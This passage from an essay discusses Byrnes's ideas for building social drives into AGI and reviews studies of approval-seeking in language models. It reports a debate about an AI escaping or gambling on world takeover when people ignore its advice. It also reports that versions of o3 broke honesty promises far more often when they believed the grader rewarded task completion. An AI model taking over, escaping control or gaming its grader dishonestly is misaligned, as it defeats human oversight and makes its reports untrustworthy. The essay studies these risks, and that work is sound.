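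He prefers the second for an AI because it depends less on pleasing anyone in particular. He would make confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. Any capable AI would try to avoid confusion, but combined with Approval Reward, a love of understanding might also make it proud of explaining things honestly to others. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change anything, and it would advise people on protecting the world from dangerous AI. He doesn't want an ordinary helpful assistant because most people don't find it helpful when an assistant keeps pressing a point after they have agreed to disagree.

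Byrnes admits that he is partly describing himself. His own honesty is his main evidence that the desire-first route works, but he has also spent his life among people who could catch him lying. He plans to compare his theory with personality research, which could at least show whether curious people tend to be unusually honest.

He also expects that people might ignore the AI's advice. If the AI cared a lot about the future, it might respond by escaping and acting on its own. Its advice wouldn't be much use if it cared too little.

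One commenter would rely on risk aversion instead of social drives, arguing that a sufficiently risk-averse AI should prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes objects that honest advice can be a gamble too, because people may reject it and leave everyone, including the AI, exposed to a more dangerous system. If a takeover had a 50% chance of success, the AI would prefer honest advice only if people were more than 50% likely to follow it. The commenter replies that people could let the AI act without asking first, but Byrnes thinks it would then already be out of control.

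### What can animal research offer a designer?

Researchers have found a brain circuit in mice that helps them win contests, and a programmer could imitate it by making an AI push harder after each win. Few people would want such an AI. Reversing the effect would produce an AI that gives up easily, which is different from one that respects people.

No one has identified a brain circuit for respect. Even the monkeys that groomed food providers may have valued only the food. An AI that valued humans only for what they provided would stop valuing them once they had nothing left to offer.

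Byrnes compares his approach in *"Act-based approval-directed agents"* to that of the Wright brothers, who learned from soaring birds without copying them. But the Wrights could watch birds fly, whereas nobody has yet observed Approval Reward in a brain. The essay in Asterisk reports that a large share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution put many specific drives there, but it doesn't show which ones. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests that scientists could map all the connections in a mouse brain within years, which might help them find the cells involved.

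### Do language models already seek approval?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then reward it for good answers. When people judge the answers, a model can score higher by flattering or agreeing with them. In other cases, a program called a grader scores the answers, for example by testing code the model wrote.

Pleasing the grader and doing what the developers intend usually call for the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell which a model is aiming for. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what copies of OpenAI's o3 believed by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another learned the opposite. They then gave each copy a task it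 could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early version's odds of breaking its promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewards finishing. The same belief raised the late version's odds about 68-fold. The late version could behave very honestly, but its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

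Later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leaders instead, further training made much less difference, so later versions probably weren't just responding more to everything they had read. The versions tested had no safety training and the tasks mostly involved coding, so the percentages may not apply to models the public uses.

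This is approval-seeking, but there is no sign that it comes from a status drive. The developers rewarded o3 for doing tasks well, not for being admired, and it seems to have learned that satisfying the grader brings reward. The grader is only a scoring program, so a high score from it doesn't improve the model's standing with anyone. Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether the model values a good score for itself or wants it for another reason, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

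Language models can also defer to rank. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two copies of the same small model rate film reviews, then see each other's ratings. The copy labelled a "junior trainee" moved towards its partner's rating 59% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy labelled a "senior expert and team leader". When a weaker model got the senior label, both models deferred about 75% of the time. The models may have learned from human writing how juniors and seniors usually behave, which would not require a desire for status.

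Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to test for something closer to a desire for prestige. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that leading programmers admire code with single quotation marks while the grader prefers double ones, and teach another copy the opposite. A model that cares only about its score should follow the grader. If it followed the programmers instead, the researchers could tell it that nobody would learn who had written the code. A model that wanted to be admired should then stop following the programmers. One that took pride in its work, as Byrnes hopes an AGI might, should keep following them, but a model that simply trusted their taste would do the same.
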